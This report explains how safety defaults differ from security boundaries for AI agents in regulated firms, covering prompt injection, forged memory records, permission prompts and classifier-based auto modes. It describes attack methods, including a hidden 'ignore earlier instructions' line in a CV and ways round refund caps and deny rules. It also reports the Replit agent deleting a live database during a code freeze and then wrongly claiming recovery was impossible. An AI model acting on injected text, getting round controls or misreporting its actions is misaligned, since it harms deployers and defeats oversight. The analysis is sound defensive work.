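# Safety defaults and security boundaries for AI agents in regulated industries

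## What a safety default and a security boundary are

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by choosing and running actions through software tools. A coding agent edits files and runs programs. An agent at a bank, an insurer or a hospital might search customer records, send messages or pay out money. Whoever deploys an agent will want to limit what it does, and there are two kinds of limit, which can look identical on a settings page. A safety default is a protective setting that applies until someone with access to it changes it. A security boundary separates areas with different levels of trust, and it holds whatever the agent or its user tries.

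### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that connects it to its instructions, its tools and the environment in which programs run. Anthropic, which develops Claude, defines the harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. A tool call is a request from the model for the harness to run one action, such as a database query, a payment or a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The model writes the tool's name and the details of the request. The harness reads that text, runs the action if nothing stops it, and adds the result to what the model reads next. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop that turns each input into either more tool calls or a reply to the user.

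The loop can repeat many times for one request. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a user asks Codex to fix a bug in a login module, and the agent reads several files, runs the tests, edits the code, reruns the tests, fixes a formatting error and runs the tests again. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and few users will follow them all.

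A firm can place a control in the text that the model reads, in the harness between the request and the action, in the operating system around the programs that the agent starts, or in the system that receives the request. In each case, the effect in the world is what matters. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's statement that it has booked a flight from whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, and a control on bookings has to govern the reservation.

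A model reads text from many sources, some of which may be hostile. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may obey. Databases have long had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this because a database engine handles commands and data differently, and a properly written query keeps them apart. A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, whoever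 wrote it.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. In August 2026, Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* found that models still treat administrators' guidelines, users' instructions and other input in almost the same way.

### Two separate questions

A safety default is the setting that applies unless someone changes it. A security boundary determines what happens when someone or something tries to cross it. Knowing a system's defaults does not tell you how its boundaries will hold, and knowing its boundaries does not tell you its defaults.

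A security boundary can be off by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox in which the operating system restricts the files that the agent's commands can change and the network addresses they can reach. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, calls the sandbox a boundary and notes that it is off until the user turns it on. Windows containers, which run a program apart from the rest of the machine, are a similar case. Under process isolation, all containers share the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. Under Hyper-V isolation, each container has its own kernel inside a light virtual machine. Microsoft regards only Hyper-V isolation as a security boundary. It is the default on Windows 10 Pro and Enterprise, but Windows Server uses process isolation by default, according to Microsoft's *Define Windows Server and Hyper-V containers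 and isolation modes*.

Conversely, an organisation can lock a setting that was never a boundary. Claude Code lets users write rules that deny certain commands, such as any command that begins with the Unix instruction for deleting files and folders. If an administrator puts such a rule in managed settings, which override the files that ordinary users edit, employees cannot remove it. But the agent can still delete the files by running a script that deletes them, because the rule checks only how the command begins. UT Austin describes such rules as guardrails against accidents.

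Some controls are neither safety defaults nor security boundaries. Administrator protection, a Windows feature that asks for approval of each administrative task, is off by default. Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026) states that the feature is not a formal security boundary.

| | In force if nobody touches the setting | Off until someone turns it on |
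|---|---|---|
| **Holds against an attempt to cross it** | Hyper-V isolation for containers on Windows 10 Pro and Enterprise | Hyper-V isolation for containers on Windows Server; Claude Code's sandbox |
| **Gives way to a determined attempt** | A Claude Code deny rule that an administrator has locked for all employees | Administrator protection in Windows, as of August 2026 |

Some products, such as Codex, have one setting for what the agent can access and another for when it must ask for approval. A user can therefore let the agent ask less often without changing its file and network limits. UT Austin recommends that users choose both settings deliberately.

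### The reference monitor

The distinction is older than language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of specialists how to make that safe. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that no commercial system was suitable. The designers had assumed a benign environment, so the existing controls were "there to contain accidents or errors". The panel was worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes a program to reach data that the account does not cover. An agent under prompt injection is in much the same position, because it has a valid login, can often write and run programs, and is pursuing a goal chosen by an outsider.

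The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user or program may do. The list can be a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

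The requirement that the check always run is demanding, because any program allowed to skip it becomes part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small. Anderson applied this reasoning to the HIS 635, a computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. To read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. GCOS III therefore had to meet the same requirements, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

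The size requirement also reflects a low opinion of testing by attack. The Air Force's contemporaries used "tiger teams", groups of specialists who tried to break into a system and listed the holes they found. Anderson objected that a team's failure to break in is no basis for calling the system secure, because its security state is still unknown. Similarly, if testers try several hundred injected prompts on an agent and none works, they have learned something about those prompts and about how hard the attack is, but they have not shown that a security boundary exists.

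A machine that was unsafe for general programming could still host a secure query system, provided that its users had only the query facilities and could write no programs, and that every request for data went through the check. The people who built and maintained the system still had to be trustworthy, because any of them could leave a hidden way in. By the same reasoning, an agent with three narrow tools is far easier to confine than an agent with a shell. The reference monitor also depends on the system correctly identifying who is making each request. If an agent works under an employee's login, its requests look the same as the employee's, so the monitor lets it do whatever the employee may do.

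Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among their design principles in 1975. Wikipedia's article *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* summarizes this principle as basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. A request that no rule mentions is therefore denied. Defaults and boundaries often work together in this way, with the default covering requests that the boundary's rules leave out.

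### What a maker promises to fix

Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows, first published in 2018, explain how the company handles reported flaws. If a flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance. Otherwise, Microsoft by default leaves the flaw for a later version of Windows. The company may make exceptions in both directions.

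The criteria define a boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. They list ten in Windows, including those between ordinary programs and the kernel and between one virtual machine and another. Only components that Microsoft has named count as boundaries. Microsoft fixes certain security features, such as BitLocker disk encryption, on the same terms as boundaries, but does not extend those terms to features it classes as defence in depth. These help against a threat but have limits by design. Microsoft reasons that bypassing one poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker also needs a flaw in a boundary or some other technique, such as tricking the user.

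User Account Control, which asks a Windows user to confirm before a program changes the system, is on the defence-in-depth list. It is the closest precursor of the permission prompt, in which an agent's harness asks a person to approve an action. Microsoft does not plan to fix User Account Control bypasses and offers no bounty for finding them. Softpedia's *Microsoft Top Vista Mitigations Are Not Security Features* reported remarks from the Windows Vista period in which a Microsoft speaker wished that User Account Control could be a boundary, but cited compatibility with existing applications and a burden out of proportion to the benefit for users. The speaker still thought such features were worth having without a guarantee.

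Under Microsoft's criteria, a boundary also applies only to particular users or programs. There is a boundary between an ordinary program and the kernel, but Microsoft recognises none between an administrator and the main Windows kernel, since administrators can disable security features and uninstall updates. An agent running under an administrator's account therefore has the same freedom as the administrator, so a control can be a boundary for one deployment of an agent but not for another on the same machine.

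A maker can also change whether it treats a feature as a security boundary. When Microsoft announced Administrator protection in 2024, it called the feature a new security boundary, told readers not to confuse it with User Account Control, and planned to switch the feature on by default. It also promised to fix any reported security bugs in it. Microsoft's *Administrator protection*, a documentation page, repeated that promise even after the company had pulled back a release from October 2025. By August 2026, Microsoft no longer classed the feature as a security boundary and shipped it switched off, although its central idea, a separate hidden account for administrative work, was the same.

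The label changed in the opposite direction for Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which restrict what an agent's programs can reach. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) reported a warning in Microsoft's documentation that nobody should treat MXC profiles as security boundaries yet. In August Microsoft nevertheless called one form of MXC "a fast, lightweight boundary" for coding agents. Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October 2026, the day before the first stable release, according to the online notes *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*. The notes record no change to the underlying isolation on that date and advise continuing to treat MXC as a guardrail. A buyer relying only on Microsoft's wording could have reached opposite conclusions within a few weeks.

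### Four tests

This report draws four tests for any control on an agent from these sources. Anderson and Microsoft were writing about operating systems, and neither they nor David C put the four tests together.

1. Does something outside the model, and beyond the agent's reach, enforce the control? This adapts the requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof. David C likewise advises designers to rely on deterministic safeguards, built from something other than a language model, that constrain what the system can do. A settings file that the agent can edit fails, even though it lies outside the model.

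2. Who can loosen it? The answer should be a list of people and programs. If the agent is on the list, or can act as someone who is, the control does not bind it.

3. Does every route to the effect pass through it? UT Austin gives a simple failure. A rule can stop Claude Code's file-reading tool from opening a user's private keys, and the agent can still print the same file with a shell command.

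4. Does its maker treat a bypass as a vulnerability? A maker who does will normally repair it and tell customers. Where the maker does not, customers have to assume that known bypasses stay open.

A control is not a security boundary against an agent that can alter or bypass it, however good the control's record. It also offers no protection against people who can loosen it. The maker's attitude to bypasses matters more for the future, because a mechanism that holds today will need repair when someone finds a hole in it. Size has no separate test, but it affects how much confidence the other answers deserve, because nobody can be sure that a check covers every route if the check is too large to analyse.

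### One refund limit, written four ways

Suppose an insurer has an agent answer complaints by email and lets it refund up to 500 dollars of premium. The agent reads the customer's messages and policy record and sends refund requests to the payment system. One customer's email contains a hidden line stating that a supervisor has approved a refund of 4,000 dollars.

The insurer could write the limit as an instruction, such as "never refund more than 500 dollars", in the text the model reads at the start of its work. Staff can loosen the limit by editing the instructions, and anyone whose email the agent reads can in effect do the same, because the model receives the insurer's instructions and the customer's email as one stream of text. Nothing outside the model enforces the limit, so if the model writes a tool call for a 4,000 dollar refund, the harness runs it. The model's developer probably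 won't treat one such lapse as a vulnerability to patch, because the weakness lies in how language models work. The model may still follow the instruction nearly all the time, which makes it a useful default.

With a permission prompt, the harness compares the amount with 500 dollars and asks a claims handler to approve anything larger. That comparison takes place outside the model, so the text of an email can't change its result. The email can still influence what the handler reads if the agent writes the explanation and repeats the story about the supervisor. The handler can approve the payment without checking it, and whoever configures the harness can switch the prompt off. The agent may also be able to get around the prompt. If it has a shell and can open a file containing a password for the payment system, it can send the request directly. It can also pay out 4,000 dollars in eight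 refunds of 500 without triggering a prompt. The precedent of User Account Control suggests that the maker might not treat a bypass as a vulnerability.

Under a classifier rule, a second model, separate from the agent's own, reviews each proposed action and is instructed to block refunds above 500 dollars. The insurer can keep the customer's email away from this model, which removes the easiest line of attack. The classifier will still have a miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. If the miss rate is 2 per cent and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 64 per cent for fifty attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. An administrator can also rewrite the rule, and the classifier does not check payment requests that bypass the harness. Cursor's *Agent Security* describes the run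 modes of its coding agent, including one that uses a classifier, as best-effort guardrails.

The last option is a cap in the payment system. The insurer gives the agent its own login, and the payment system rejects any refund above 500 dollars from that login. The check only compares two numbers, so it is simple enough to verify completely. It rejects a request for 4,000 dollars however often or persuasively the agent asks. Only the payments team can raise the cap, as long as the agent holds no credential that would let it do so. If a refund of 4,000 dollars got through, the insurer and its supplier would have a fault to repair.

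The cap is a boundary only if the agent can't get around it by another route. An agent that can also issue goodwill credits or reduce a customer's premium may reach 4,000 dollars that way. It could also split the amount into eight refunds of 500 dollars, each within the cap, so the insurer needs a limit on the total as well. If that limit is 5,000 dollars of refunds a day for the agent's login, then the blast radius, the harm that the agent could still do after all enforced controls are counted, is 5,000 dollars a day by this route. Without a limit on the total, it is 500 dollars times the number of refunds that the agent can issue before somebody notices. The cap may also be a boundary that is off by default, if the payment product supports limits for each login but leaves the field blank until a customer fills it in.

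The cap also does not determine whether a 400-dollar refund is due. The agent decides that for refunds below the limit, so the insurer still depends on the wording of the agent's instructions, the classifier and the attention of staff.

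## Rules written into the agent's instructions

A company that wants its coding agent to leave live customer records alone might write "never touch production data" in the agent's instructions. Such a rule usually goes into the system prompt, which the harness places ahead of every conversation, or into a project file that the harness loads when work begins. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md for this, and Cursor uses .cursorrules. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in production use and found that 14 let users write policies. Few users can write in a formal policy language, so most of these policies are ordinary prose, and the agent interprets them with the same model that a prompt injection may already have misled. Wang and colleagues call this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

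### How the rule reaches the model

A rule in the system prompt goes into the same sequence of tokens as the user's request and the result of each tool call. By the time the model writes a database command, the rule may be thousands of tokens back, behind source code, error messages and a third-party web page. Markers in the sequence show which parts came from the system prompt, the user or a document. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, found traces of these markers in the internal activity of four models. Simple classifiers trained on that activity could tell the sources apart with at least 97.5 per cent accuracy, but their accuracy fell to chance when Leong removed the markers. A further test suggested that the classifiers were picking up formatting and wording, so the result doesn't show that the models have a general representation of who is entitled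 to give instructions.

Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than text from a web page, but a rule there against deleting data still only makes the model less likely to attempt a deletion. If the rest of the text makes a deletion likely enough, the model can write the tool call and the harness will run it. This might happen because clearing the database looks like the way to fix an error, or because someone has left a note claiming that an administrator approved the deletion. If the database login has no permission to delete, the same call returns an error, whatever the model has read. This is why NVIDIA's *Agent Blueprint Patterns* tells designers that a prompt is not a security boundary.

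The model also has to work out which actions would break the rule. In one of Leong's experiments, a record in the agent's memory marked a directory as protected, and false notices called for a general clean-up. Models often deleted the parent folder, which contained the protected directory. Two other models judged 1,647 of these replies and classed 62 per cent as both reporting a deletion and stating or implying that the protected directory was safe. The file system was simulated, but on a real one the protected directory would probably have been deleted too. Across 29 models, the average failure rate was 1.2 per cent when only calls that named the protected directory counted as failures, and 12.9 per cent when calls on the parent folder counted too. Leong chose the broader measure after seeing the data.

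### Forged permission

Leong's study first appeared in August 2026 and was heavily revised by Leong in October. Its main subject is self-arbitration, in which the model decides which of several conflicting instructions to follow. The agent in the study is a file assistant with a tool that deletes files. The attacker can't change the system prompt but can write to the agent's memory, the notes it carries between sessions.

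In the central experiment, Leong planted a memory record that falsely claimed the authority to order a deletion. Ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each went through 150 trials in each of four conditions. In the first, the model received the forged record. In the next two, it also received a shorter or longer instruction to examine the record before acting. The fourth replaced the forged record with a harmless maintenance note. The harness logged each tool call without running it. The system prompt did not forbid deletion, so the experiment measured how readily models accept a false claim of authority, not whether they obey an explicit rule.

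Without the instruction to examine the record, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the delete tool every time. Four other models did so in 15 to 40 of their 150 trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. With either version of the instruction, the two Claude models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash made no deletions. The other three of the ten models accounted for all 509 deletions in 3,000 trials. GPT-4.1-mini deleted 6 times under the shorter version and 150 times under the longer one, which ended with a direction to proceed with the user's request.

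Two other models acted as judges and found that the reply called the record forged or unverifiable in only 25 of the 509 deletions. Those 25 cases contain just 12 distinct replies, because repeated trials often produced identical text. Models expressed doubt in 2,508 replies and went on to delete in only 1 per cent of those cases, so the usual failure was to accept the record as genuine. The August version had instead reported that GPT-4.1-mini detected the forgery in 98.7 per cent of trials and deleted in 99.3 per cent. Leong withdrew that reading in October because the keyword search behind it had mostly counted sentences denying that anything was forged.

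A model's suspicion was also a poor guide to whether a record was hostile. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed doubt about the harmless note in all 150 trials. But when a casual message from a colleague gave a reason for deleting old files, each of the ten models, including both Claude models, complied in at least 71 of 150 trials.

In other tests by Leong, the system prompt prohibited deletion, which is closer to a rule like "never touch production data". In one test, a user asked for a deletion, and the agent's memory contained a claim that its permissions had been temporarily raised. GPT-4.1-mini deleted in 50 of 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 and GPT-5.5 in none. Without that claim in memory, none of the three models deleted anything.

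A larger test ran 50 new attack texts on 15 models, ten times each. Of the 7,500 trials, 132 (1.8 per cent) ended in a deletion, and GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of them. Twelve models had none. Leong then tried attack texts from a different model on a wider group of 34 models. The deletion rate was 3.7 per cent, and nearly all the deletions came from GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while GPT-4.1-mini deleted in 1 per cent of its trials. A firm that tests its rule against one set of attacks could therefore easily choose the wrong model as the safe one. It could also mistake inactivity for obedience, since in one arrangement of the messages Gemini 3 Flash Preview never deleted anything, even when the user had authorised it.

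Leong's case for enforcing rules outside the context doesn't depend on these rates. An attacker who can write to the agent's memory controls every word of the claim, so the model can't tell from the wording whether an administrator wrote it. Software outside the model can check the record's cryptographic signature and whether the agent has permission to delete in a given folder. Leong's prototype rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused, expired or unsigned records. In 1,350 trials, the agent deleted no file outside its permitted folder. But the prototype couldn't tell whether anyone wanted a permitted deletion. When a correctly signed record carried a hostile request to delete files inside the permitted folder, the agent deleted them in 31 of 42 trials.

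### The Replit deletion

A written rule can also fail without an attack. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, an order to make no further changes, but the agent then deleted data from the live database. According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, the agent afterwards wrote, "I understand you're not okay with me making database changes without permission", and said it had violated Lemkin's instructions. This after-the-fact account is poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

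Particle News, an aggregator, reported the loss of records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* says the data were real but the app was a demonstration. The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the database. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. The Stack considered the affair overblown and faulted Lemkin for believing what the agent said about recovery.

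Heise online reported that Replit used one database for previews, testing and production at the time. Wang and colleagues likewise trace the incident to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production during development work. The freeze was an instruction that left this access in place, so the agent could still carry out the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". In the same post, which NDTV quoted, he said Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". According to Fortune (2025), the company also promised better rollback and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without putting live code at risk.

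Replit's *Production databases*, a documentation page, now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent works on the development database and reads live data through a read-only copy. It can still affect production indirectly, because if it removes a column from the development database, the same change reaches production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user to approve them, so protection here depends on the user's attention. The restriction covers only the database that Replit manages, and a customer whose app stores its data elsewhere would have to arrange a similar separation there.

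### How far training has come

Developers have made models much harder to mislead since the Replit incident. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases on a single attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within a hundred. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7 about 0.1 per cent of the time on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, rising to 5 to 6 per cent after a hundred attempts by an attacker who adapts to each failure.

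Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models scored at or near the maximum, so the results no longer distinguished between them. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the model's safety report, uses a new set of 1,130 attacks that had worked against several models. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2 per cent of single attempts and in 2.0 per cent of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. These figures are not comparable with May's. The choice of model matters, since attacks on the best model from another developer, Muse Spark, succeeded in 16.5 per cent of cases within 15 attempts. A later review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reported further improvement in Anthropic's September models.

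In 129 test scenarios for browser agents, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 when it ran with two additional safeguards, one that inspects incoming text and another that can block outgoing actions. The Decoder titled its article on the result *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Without the safeguards, 3.7 per cent of attempts succeeded against the model in its extended-thinking mode, and 11 of the 129 scenarios had at least one success.

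An average rate can also hide weak spots. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking, but 13 scenarios had at least one successful attack. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about two thirds of the scenarios should have had one (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67). Only a third did, so the successes were concentrated in scenarios that must have been weaker than the average suggests. A bank or hospital won't know in advance whether its own agent resembles the weaker ones. Anthropic points out that the test favours the attacker, who in practice would know less about the target system and would risk detection with each attempt. But a single poisoned web page can reach every agent that reads it.

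All these figures concern hostile text, which played no reported part in the Replit deletion. The same system card reports that Opus 5 resists injection far better than Opus 4.8 but ignores explicit constraints about as often, and slightly more often than Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. A firm therefore can't use a low injection rate to judge how well the agent will keep to a code freeze.

Wang and colleagues compare a written rule to a promise, which is a fair description of the kind of protection it offers. A written rule fails the first of the four tests for a security boundary, and better training changes only how often the model breaks it. The comparison does understate how reliable the best current models are, since they resist most attacks even under hard testing.

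### What written rules are good for

A written prohibition can prevent a large share of failures. Leong tested one fixed attack on OpenAI's o4-mini under two system prompts, each with a matching user request. The model carried out the deletion in 96 per cent of trials when the system prompt allowed it and in 40.5 per cent when it did not. In another test, defensive wording cut GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. Such wording may not stop a determined attacker, though. An automated attacker got past GPT-4.1-mini's strongest prompt defence within 50 queries without ever seeing the defence's text.

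Instructions can also cover cases that a fixed rule can't. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting every temporary file in a project, where safety depends on how the user works. A few sentences can specify which files matter and when the agent should stop and ask. Instructions can also describe the enforced limits, so that the agent spends less time on requests that the system will reject. The agent still needs guidance on decisions within those limits, such as refunds below the insurer's cap.

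Instructions need retesting whenever the model changes. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists approval rules in system prompts as one area where the company's newest model behaves differently from earlier ones. Customers may not be able to see the change. Leong found that, under the same system prompt and attack, GPT-4.1 performed a deletion in 1 of 126 trials on one version of the provider's servers and in 16 of 74 on another, although the model's name was the same.

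## Approval of each action, by a person or by a classifier

A written rule affects what the model tries to do. A check on each action happens after the model writes a tool call and before the harness runs it. The harness can either show a person a permission prompt or send the action to a classifier. Claude Code long used permission prompts by default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, which uses a classifier.

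### How a permission prompt works

Suppose a coding agent tries to publish its changes to the company's shared repository. The model writes a tool call containing the command, and the harness checks the command against the user's and the organisation's permission rules. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule prompts the user for approval, and an allow rule lets the command run. If no rule matches, the permission mode decides. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Manual mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files without approval but stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user sees the proposed command and approves or refuses it.

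Anthropic notes that Claude Code itself, rather than the model, enforces permission rules. When it pauses for approval, though, the user has to decide, often with little information. If the agent asks to run a script, the prompt shows the command that starts it, but the user has to know or find out what the script does.

Wang and colleagues found some form of runtime approval in 15 of the 21 agent systems they surveyed. They estimate that one request to Claude Code, such as reorganising an application's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts, which turns users into "OK-button machines". The loss of attention that follows from approving many prompts is usually called approval fatigue.

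In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and these figures don't prove that users had stopped reading. Anthropic therefore compares the prompts with plans, which Claude Code presents before it starts a larger piece of work. Users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of prompts, so they are clearly willing to turn Claude down. But a user may reject a plan because another design would be better, which has little to do with safety. Measuring attention requires showing users a command that they ought to refuse.

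### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic used a research vendor to test whether people would approve a dangerous command. The vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

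The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. Both therefore caught the same 137 commands and missed the same 110. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone.

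Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved about five in six even near the start. If a firm's staff behaved like these testers, reducing the number of prompts would still leave it with a weak check.

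Some staff might do better than the testers, who had no code, customers or job at stake and may reasonably have assumed that a destructive command would do no harm in an artificial environment. The testers also didn't know the project well enough to notice when a command was out of place. The study has no data on people such as a payments officer who reviews five requests a day, knows the accounts and answers for mistakes.

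The choice of commands may also have helped the classifier, because each was clearly dangerous, whereas many harmful actions by agents look like sensible steps towards the user's goal. The published results also don't show how often testers or auto mode refused safe commands in these sessions, and a reviewer can catch more dangerous commands by refusing more of everything. With a gap of 75 percentage points, the result is unlikely to reverse for an ordinary developer clicking through prompts, but these limitations make it a poor guide to careful review of a few important decisions.

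### How auto mode decides

Most actions do not reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the permission rules, ignoring allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. It then approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory, except in a few protected paths, such as Claude's own configuration. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and most other actions go to the classifier. Anthropic exempts edits within a project because they are routine and version control records them, so a person can review them afterwards.

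The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple reads and searches) and the project's CLAUDE.md file. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls, where hostile text is most likely to appear. If a web page contains instructions to send a password file to an outside address and the agent tries to follow them, the classifier receives the command but not the page. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like a prompt injection.

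This design can deprive the classifier of information it needs. When an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier may be unable to tell whether the job belongs to the user, because the harness removed the search result containing that information. Anthropic tried leaving in the agent's messages and the tool results, but the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which agents had overstepped. When given only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

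The decision has up to two stages. In the first, the classifier answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, the same model reviews the action again and reasons before deciding. This second stage can release an action that the first would have blocked, but it never examines one that the first let through. It therefore reduces unnecessary blocks but increases misses. In Anthropic's March tests, adding the second stage cut the share of safe actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent and raised the share of real overreach missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

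The classifier applies rules written in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* divides the prohibitions into soft and hard denials. A soft denial covers actions such as overwriting the history of a shared repository. The user can lift it with a specific request such as "force-push this branch", but not with a general one such as "clean up the repo". A hard denial applies whatever the user asks, and the built-in one covers sending data such as code or secrets to outsiders. Anthropic's documentation describes hard denials as unconditional security boundaries, but a language model still has to interpret the rule and recognise that an action falls under it. Deny rules in the permission system don't depend on that interpretation, because the harness applies them before it consults the classifier.

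When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to asking the user. Any allowed action resets the count of three, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. Even with this limit, an agent that made three independent attempts at a dangerous action would have a 43 per cent chance of getting one through if the classifier missed 17 per cent of them, by the same arithmetic as for the insurer's classifier. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that has rejected a command will probably reject it again, but an agent looking for another route changes the command each time.

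An unattended session has nobody to ask for approval. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code would end the process in that case. Its later documentation says that the action is blocked but the agent keeps working, so it can keep making attempts.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI introduced a similar check for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) presents it as an alternative to both frequent human approval and full access. The agent still works in a sandbox with the same limits, but when it needs to go beyond them, a separate reviewer agent considers the request in place of the user.

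Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often in this mode than under manual approval. The reviewer approves around 99 per cent of the requests it receives, while people using Claude Code approve 97 per cent. The two kinds of request differ too much for a direct comparison, and a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is careless.

The reviewer checks only requests to cross the sandbox's limits, so it does not check harmful actions within them. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* acknowledges this and adds that the feature "is not a deterministic security guarantee".

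### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic ran or commissioned most of the published tests of auto mode. Two groups of university researchers have tested it independently on requests that leave some doubt about what the user has authorised. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first of these tests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the same tasks with newer software, and also covers the coding agents Codex and Qwen Code.

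| Who ran the test | What it covered | Result for auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work | Blocked 0.4% of safe actions |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Missed 5.7% |
| Research vendor for Anthropic, 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Missed 11%; people missed 86.4% |
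| Apollo Research with Anthropic, 2026 | Synthetic attacks inserted into coding sessions | Missed 12% before improvements, 7% after |
| Trajectory Labs for Anthropic, July 2026 | 720 prompt injection attempts | No attack succeeded |
| Anthropic, May–June 2026 | Production sessions already flagged for review | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4%, against 6.3% under manual approval |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 out-of-scope actions after ambiguous requests | Missed 81%; blocked 20% of safe actions |
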